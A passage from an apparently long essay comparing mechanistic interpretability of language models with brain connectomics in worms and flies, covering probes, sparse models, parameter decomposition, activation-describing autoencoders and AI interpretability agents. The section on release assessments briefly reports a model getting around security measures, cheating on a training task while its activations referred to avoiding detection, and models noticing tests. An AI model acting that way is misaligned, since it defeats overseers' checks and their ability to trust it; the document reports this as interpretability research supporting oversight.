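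These results are damaging, but they come from tasks in which researchers already knew what they were looking for. A linear probe for harmful requests, for example, must be trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless ones. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough to test an idea about a model, but expect that coming up with the idea will often be the hardest part. Researchers would have had to suspect that Haiku planned its rhymes before they could train a probe to detect the planning.

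Smith and colleagues partly agree. They still recommend sparse autoencoders for investigating mysterious behaviour, and used one to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. Anthropic was still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in June 2026, according to its *Circuits Updates*.

### What the weights reveal by themselves

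An attribution graph describes what happened on one prompt. A connectome is more like the weights, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such a map in the connections between transcoder features, which they call a "connectome" of the substitute network. This worked for simple arithmetic, where features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", for example, connect to a feature that makes the model output a number ending in 5. But they found most of the other connections hard to understand.

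One reason is interference, as in the earlier example of three features sharing two units. The features lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a later unit detects the first feature by reading along the direction (1, 0). It connects to that feature with a strength of 1 and to each of the others with a strength of −0.5. If only one feature is active at a time and the unit turns negative totals into zero, the two negative connections never affect its output. The map shows all three connections, and someone could tell that only one matters only by knowing which features occur together.

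Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, measured how closely a map of this kind matches a model's activity. They adapted their method from brain imaging, where researchers compare the nerve fibres between brain regions with how much the regions' activity rises and falls together. They used attention heads in place of brain regions.

For each pair of heads in different layers, they calculated a structural connection from the weights alone. It is large if the earlier head writes its output in directions that the later head reads. One of its three parts is

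‖*W*ₒᵥ(earlier head) × *W*_qk(later head)‖

where the first matrix describes what a head writes, the second describes how a head decides which words to attend to, and the bars stand for the overall size of the product. They then ran the model on ordinary text, recorded how much each head contributed at every word, and calculated the correlation between each pair of heads. Finally, they compared the two sets of numbers.

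In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the correlation between structure and function was 0.075, so the structural measure accounted for about 0.6 percent of the variation in how heads were active together. The correlation was 0.173 in the early layers and 0.011 in the late ones. Two smaller models had overall correlations close to zero, but very different patterns across their layers. The correlation reached 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M, while in GPT-2 small it was 0.20 in both the middle and late layers.

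Anyone can run Llama and obtain its activity exactly, so these figures reflect the limits of the summary rather than missing information in the weights. The summary measures how strongly one head could affect another, whether or not it does so on real text, and it omits the MLPs. Two heads may also be active together because both respond to a third. A weak correlation between a brain's wiring and its activity could arise in the same way, even if the wiring diagram were complete.

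Li and colleagues had more success with activity. They grouped GPT-2 small's attention heads by correlations in their activity, then compared the groups with the seven roles that 26 heads play in the known circuit that chooses Mary over John. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups' agreement with the roles was 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.05 for a network with random weights and about 0.17 when the team shuffled the roles among the heads.

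They also report that 81 to 85 percent of the heads fell into the main group for their role. This is only modest evidence that the grouping works, because putting every head into one group would score 100 percent, and the random network scored 70. Still, the method found part of a known circuit without anyone specifying the task, though it has not yet found an unknown circuit.

The anonymous paper *A Path Already Walked* warns that this kind of analysis can easily go wrong. It recommends that anyone who treats a transformer as a network state what the nodes and links are, which text they used, what random network they compared the transformer with, and what behaviour the result should predict. Otherwise, a finding may only reflect how someone prepared the data.

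The paper proposes eight tests, each with a condition for failure, but reports no experiments. One test is whether the best-connected heads are linked to one another more than they would be in a random network where each head keeps the same number of links. The idea fails if they are not, or if these heads are no more important to the model than others. Li and colleagues meet most of these requirements, but they do not use their maps to predict what a model will do.

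### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers whose weights are easier to read. During training on Python code, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each of 20 simple tasks.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The model could still do the task when the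 researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a positive value and averages this over all the text so far. For illustration, suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, anything else counts as 0, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15. A list inside a list has two opening brackets, so after 10 symbols the average is 0.2 and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. After 20 symbols with no more opening brackets, the average is 0.1 and the model wrongly writes one.

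Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed that the whole model made it. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. Their prediction meets the standard that Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection implies, since they used a short explanation to correctly predict a failure on unusual inputs, although the model was very small.

The experiment also shows that the layout of ordinary networks slows interpretability even when researchers have complete access. Sparse and ordinary models are equally accessible, but among models that predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse ones were about 16 times smaller. Pope suspected that layout mattered when he argued that sparse wiring makes brains easier to read.

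Even so, the weights alone were rarely enough. The four main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found it without knowing the task. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and they think that circuit would have been difficult to find this way. They also chose the circuits they studied in detail because these seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

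*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with small networks that translate between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark.

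### Taking ordinary weights apart

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for interpretable parts in the weights of a network that wasn't trained to be interpretable. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. Each piece reads from one direction in the activations and writes to another.

There are many ways to do this. Consider a matrix that passes on two numbers, *a* and *b*, unchanged. One piece could copy *a* and another could copy *b*. Alternatively, one piece could send the average of the two to both outputs, while a second adds half the difference to the first output and subtracts it from the second:

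*a* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

*b* = (*a* + *b*)/2 − (*a* − *b*)/2

The weights are the same under both splits, so they can't show which is better. But if *a* and *b* are never active together, the first split needs only one piece at a time, while the second always needs two. Researchers therefore have to run the network on text to choose between them.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for pieces of a language model, only a few of which matter for any given word. They also require that switching off the others, in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged. During training, an algorithm searches for the combinations that change the output most. This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together, which would not detect pieces whose effects cancel out.

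Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active pieces. On average, 205 of them matter at any one word. Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. In one attention layer, a piece that responds to the word "it" works with another that responds to verbs such as "is", and together they detect phrases like "it is". Most pieces in the attention layers span several heads, so studying one head at a time would show only fragments of them. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

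The method did not use more pieces when more were available, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones as the number of available features increased. This suggests that the number of pieces depends on the network and not just on the researchers' settings.

The pieces are an imperfect account of the model. With all of them switched on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training. With only the pieces that supposedly mattered for each word, it did as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent. That compares well with an earlier sparse autoencoder, which replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and reduced its performance to the equivalent of 10 percent of its training, though comparing such different models is risky. The pieces also withstood a shorter search for damaging combinations, but a longer one made the output completely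 unlike the original's.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) narrows down the possible splits by tying each piece to features it reads or writes. The paper demonstrates the method on Qwen-3-8B, a model about 120 times larger, and uses it to recover mechanisms behind the Mary and John circuit.

### Interpretability in release assessments

Anthropic now uses some of these tools when it decides whether a model is safe to release. Its system card (testing report) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

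*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of interpretability work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that searched training records for unusually strong activations of chosen features. The system found cases where the model got around security measures. In another case, a feature labelled as guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label describes the kind of text that activates the feature, so it does not establish that the model felt guilty.

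The newest tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The first model receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is better. They measured success with a score similar to the *R*² that Randi and colleagues used for the worm, where 1 is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

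The method helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any Russian, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* also reports that when Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions referred to ways of avoiding detection.

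The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a dynasty, they may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. The training rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the activation, but does not directly reward true ones.

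The researchers therefore check the descriptions by other means. For the couplet about the rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with the related words, and converted the difference between the two versions into a change in Opus 4.6's activations. This altered the rhyme as intended about half the time.

It is harder to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, because nobody can observe its beliefs directly. But the descriptions mentioned testing more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators with these descriptions found the cause of the problem more often than those with other tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had worse results with most tools that examine a model's internals.

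These practical benefits are real, but they fall short of mechanistic explanations. A description covers what an activation seems to contain, not how the network computed it or what it will do next, and nobody can fully explain the model that writes the description either. Interpretability also didn't determine Anthropic's biggest release decision of the spring, which was not to make Mythos Preview generally available. In the system card, Anthropic attributes that decision to the large increase in the model's capabilities.

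### Fast experiments without a list of parts

Full access has made experiments faster. Lindsey and colleagues say that a practiced reader can usually understand the overall picture in an attribution graph within one or two hours, though checking it takes longer. Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to map how neurons in the head respond to one another. Interpretability researchers have also discovered mechanisms they did not expect, such as the planned rhymes, whereas most published fly simulations have covered functions that people already understood. In both speed and discovery, work on artificial networks is well ahead of the brain simulations, and it made this progress in much less time.

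The lead over biology is much smaller for complete explanations. Gao and colleagues write that people still understand very little about how language models work. The best account of a whole behaviour, the quotation circuit, comes from a network built to be easy to interpret. In ordinary models, researchers have explained parts of many behaviours, which is roughly what biologists have done for the worm and the fly.

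Deciding what counts as a part of an artificial network is still difficult. Biologists can see where one neuron ends and the next begins, but a feature's boundaries depend on the tool used to find it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had divided "say *during*" into narrower features, and larger transcoders divided it further.

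Even with full access to a network, researchers can misidentify what a part does. Addition should be the easiest case, because they can try every pair of small numbers and record when each feature is active. Before doing so, Ameisen and colleagues had labelled the features from examples of text, and many of their labels were wrong. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can list every input for a feature that concerns refusals or deception, so such mistakes are much harder to find there.

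A mechanism can also depend on a feature that is not active. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. If a name is familiar but Haiku has little other information about the person, this suppression can lead it to make up an answer. The fly's Phantom cells, whose role Shiu and colleagues' model missed, seem to work similarly.

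All the information is available in Haiku, but an attribution graph shows only active features. On any prompt, nearly all of the 30 million features are inactive, mostly for reasons unrelated to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found the important inactive features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up Michael Batkin. This method depends on someone thinking of the right pair of questions.

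## Whether the difficulty grows with size

Thinking of the right pair of questions is manageable for one behaviour in a small commercial model, and research on the fruit fly suggests that difficulty does not simply rise with size. The FlyWire brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, yet models based on the fly's wiring have predicted more of its circuits than worm models have of the worm's. This weakens the pessimists' argument that, since biologists could not simulate even the worm's 302 neurons, such work will become hopeless as models grow.

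### Why the fly has been easier

Part of the answer is that the number of neurons is a poor measure of size. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin et al., 2024) counts 77,536 neurons, more than half of those in the fly's brain, that lie entirely within the optic lobes, where the same circuits repeat in each column. The fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, but the paper sorts FlyWire's neurons into 8,453 types, which is only about 28 times the worm's neuron count. But repetition explains only the success in vision, since the feeding circuit that Shiu and colleagues modelled has no such columns.

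Many fly neurons also spike, whereas few worm neurons do. A neuron that either fires or stays silent may be easier to predict than one whose activity varies smoothly. But spiking is unlikely to be the main reason, because Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model has no spikes and still matched most of the recordings.

Better genetic tools are a third possibility. Zanichelli and colleagues describe split-Gal4, a method that lets biologists target a single type of neuron more precisely than they can in other animals. Such tools make predictions easier to check, but not more accurate. But individual neurons deep in the fly's brain are hard to see under a microscope, because the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen through the brain scatter light.

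The most important difference is probably the standard of success. People judge the worm projects on whether they reproduce the whole animal, but the fly models on whether they predict single reflexes. Worm research met the fly models' standard in the 1980s, when Chalfie used the map to predict which interneurons control the worm's response to touch. The fly projects have also failed to produce a faithful copy of a whole animal. Zanichelli and colleagues rated simulations of several species on ten dimensions, and no simulation scored highly on all ten.

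The fly therefore shows that a much larger nervous system can contain circuits that are easy to predict. But comparing two animals that differ in so many ways can't establish whether whole brains become easier or harder to predict as they get larger.

### What it costs to map, measure and explain

Size affects the difficulty of three tasks differently: obtaining a map, finding out how the parts behave, and stating an explanation a person can hold in mind.

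The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 for recent fish larvae, according to estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues. At those rates, the worm map cost roughly $5 million and a map of a larva's 100,000 neurons costs roughly $10 million. The larger map covers over 300 times as many neurons for about twice the money.

Much of the saving came from automated tracing. In 2018, tracing one fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work on average. For FlyWire, proofreading the software's work took 19 minutes per neuron, or 33 person-years in total. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of their *Cell* paper, estimates 44 person-years for the male fly. MRC LMB's September 2026 announcement of the published version, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, gives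 the same figure.

| Map | Neurons | Person-years of proofreading | Person-years per 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a female brain (the "hemibrain", 2020) | 22,000 | 50–100 | 2.3–4.5 |
| FlyWire (2024) | 139,000 | 33 | 0.24 |
| Male brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,700 | 44 | 0.26 |

The labour per neuron did not fall between the last two maps, and Januszewski and Jain say that checking and annotating a fly brain still takes years of human effort. Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse brain with around 100 million neurons would cost $10 billion. The real price would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

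Measuring function has not become cheaper to the same extent. Technicians can image dead tissue for as long as they like, but a living animal limits how long, how fast and how deep they can record. Recording methods have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a fish larva's brain, roughly half the worm's neurons, and 1 percent of a mouse's brain.

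The number of possible perturbation experiments also grows faster than the number of neurons. The worm has about 91,000 ordered pairs of neurons in which one might influence the other, and the FlyWire connectome has about 19 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposal to test only the pairs joined by synapses, which would leave about 2 million in FlyWire, or 0.01 percent of the total. The proposal assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which is often false in the worm because neuropeptides carry signals between such neurons.

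For artificial networks, these two difficulties hardly matter. The difficulty of explanation remains, and better microscopes or faster chips do not directly reduce it, because a reader's memory and patience do not grow with the network. At one minute per feature, labelling the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. That is more than five times the labour that went into the male fly map, and it would produce only a list of labels.

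How fast the difficulty grows depends on how many different mechanisms a network contains. One explanation covers a thousand cases if the model handles them all in the same way, but each case it handles differently needs its own. Nobody knows how the number of mechanisms changes as language models grow, so pessimists cannot assume that it rises in step with the number of parameters.

### Whether one fly is like the next

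An explanation is more useful if it applies to more than one individual. *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* says that when different animals share a circuit, the computation it performs may be general.

Schlegel and colleagues asked whether FlyWire represented flies in general or was a "snowflake", a brain unlike any other. They compared its two hemispheres with the hemibrain, which came from another female. They expect 99 percent of the hemibrain's neurons to have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire. The connections between neuron types varied more. A connection of more than ten synapses in one hemisphere appeared in the others over 90 percent of the time. A connection of a single synapse in the hemibrain had only a 42 percent chance of appearing in a given hemisphere of FlyWire. Just 16 percent of connections had more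 than ten synapses, but they contained about 79 percent of all synapses.

Strong connections in one fly therefore tend to appear in another, and *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the preprint that introduced FlyWire, states that its map should be useful for studying any normal fly. The exact strengths of the connections are less consistent between flies. A quarter of the connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain have fewer than 13 in FlyWire.

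The comparison also exposed mistakes that nobody could have found in a single brain. Researchers had sorted the hemibrain's neurons into 5,235 types by shape, but Schlegel and colleagues could not reliably find about a third of these types in FlyWire. They now accept a group of cells as a type only if each cell is more like cells in a different brain than like any other cell in its own. The catalogue had become more stable by the time Berg and colleagues mapped the male, since they matched 97.5 percent of his neurons to a type in an earlier map and had to revise the types of only about 4 percent of FlyWire's neurons. Interpretability researchers could adopt a similar rule and distrust any feature that they can find in only one network or one run of their tools.

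The main exception is the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. FlyWire's fly had nearly 2,600 principal mushroom body cells on each side, while the hemibrain's fly had 1,917. Which smell inputs each cell receives is largely random. The ratio of excitation to inhibition is still similar in both flies, so a circuit can keep the same balance with different wiring.

Mineault contrasts the fly, where inherited wiring drives function, with the mammalian cortex, where function depends much more on learning. Training sets every weight in an artificial network, so we might expect two networks to differ as two flies' mushroom bodies do, rather than match like their optic lobes.

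### Whether one network is like the next

Some parts do recur across training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined Pythia-14M, a tiny language model that its developers had trained repeatedly from different random starting values. Attention heads that attend to the previous word emerged at roughly the same stage in each run.

Features can carry over between quite different models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on four language models of about a billion parameters, each from a different family. Each model had its own mapping into and out of a shared dictionary of features. During training, the models processed the same text, and the active features were selected using either all four models together or one picked at random. The shared dictionary captured 96.6 percent as much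 of the variation in the models' activations as four separate dictionaries did. Descriptions of its features also applied across models, and the team could add a new model later without changing the dictionary.

This could save a lot of labelling. But the training rewarded the models' codes for being interchangeable, so the experiment shows only that a common dictionary is possible. Researchers who studied each model alone might not find the same one. Ognev and colleagues note that separately trained autoencoders disagree on most features even when only their random starting values differ. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

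How models use their features seems to carry over less well. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and measured similarity with a score that approaches 1 when two models agree on which problems are alike. It divided each model's layers at the point where a simple probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be right. The average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that models encode a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently.

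A random-network control weakens the first half of that conclusion. In a separate comparison, untrained networks had a similarity score of 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored only 0.612. Much of the similarity in the early layers may therefore come from the networks' design rather than from training. The control does not account for the low score in the later layers.

Studies of circuits suggest the same. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models trained on computer code and found that they represented the same concepts but processed them at different depths and built up their circuits differently across layers. It concludes that "universality is a property of content, not of computational organisation," although two models are a small sample to generalise from. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models of about a billion parameters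 with different architectures had different circuits. If the same is true of the largest models, each will need its own analysis, though broader regularities may still hold within a class of models.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on size. It searched for circuits in five Pythia models under five input conditions, running each search three times with new samples. The connections it found changed from search to search, but a core common to all five conditions seemed to carry out the same computation. The probability this core gave the correct word was 72 to 107 percent of the full circuit's. The share of the core's connections that appeared in all three searches fell from 82 percent in the model with 70 million parameters to 71 percent at 160 million and 60 percent at 410 million. This suggests that circuits become harder to identify consistently as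 models grow, but these are small models, and the decline may come from the search method.

Biologists who explain a reflex in one fly can usually expect to find it in the next, whereas interpretability researchers can hope to reuse some feature labels but may have to explain the circuits again for every new model.

### Giving the work to AI

Nobody could repeat all this by hand for each release, so researchers have begun to automate it. Software already finds the parts of a circuit, but Khan and colleagues note that people still do most of the explaining of what those parts do. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an AI agent that chooses which features to study and refines its descriptions of them.

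Khan and colleagues' agents labelled up to 79 percent of parts correctly in small networks with known circuits. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments to test its ideas, but only 52 percent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team also tried the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Sonnet explained eight of the ten parts correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and was partly right about three more.

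An agent that explains single parts well can still explain large circuits poorly. If it has a 79 percent chance of explaining each part correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will get every part of a ten-part circuit right only 9 percent of the time (0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09). With 99 percent accuracy per part, it would succeed on 90 percent of ten-part circuits but only 37 percent of 100-part circuits. In this respect, explanation becomes harder with size even when it takes almost no labour.

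Scoring the agents is also difficult. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that human experts had already explained, the largest with 64 attention heads. The agent's answers looked competitive with the experts', but it did no better overall than the same model answering once from a fixed set of results. The model also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published circuits, and it could guess others from superficial cues.

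Some of the experts' answers were doubtful too. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. They propose a test that needs no expert, based on the idea that two parts that do the same job should be interchangeable. Stronger models have since replaced those in both studies, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

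A more basic objection would remain even if the scores were higher. If one AI produces an explanation and only another AI can check it, people have to trust the second AI as well, and may understand the first no better than before. Ellie Pavlick's complaint about AI models of the brain also applies here.

How serious this is depends on what the AI produces. The averaging rule that makes a small model close a nested list wrongly would be just as clear if an AI had discovered it, because a person can read it in a sentence and try it on a long list. Other results may be simple individually but too numerous for anyone to learn. Schlegel and colleagues collected over 870,000 annotations for FlyWire and call them a "human-readable parts list". No one knows them all, but a biologist can look up a neuron and compare its entry with the images. Millions of AI-written feature labels could likewise serve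 as a better map of the network.

An explanation might also be too long or too strange for anyone to follow. People could still test its predictions, which might be enough for some safety purposes. But they would be relying on it without knowing why the network behaves as it does, just as they would with a running copy of the network.

People can at least measure how reliable the AI's work is. Khan and colleagues used two AI judges from different companies, kept the lower score, and found substantial agreement with human ratings of 17 parts. Similarly, if people check 1,000 random labels and find 50 wrong, then roughly 4 to 6 percent of the whole list is probably wrong, whether it has 100,000 entries or 30 million. But if only one of 30 million labels hid something dangerous, a sample of 1,000 would have a one in 30,000 chance of including it.
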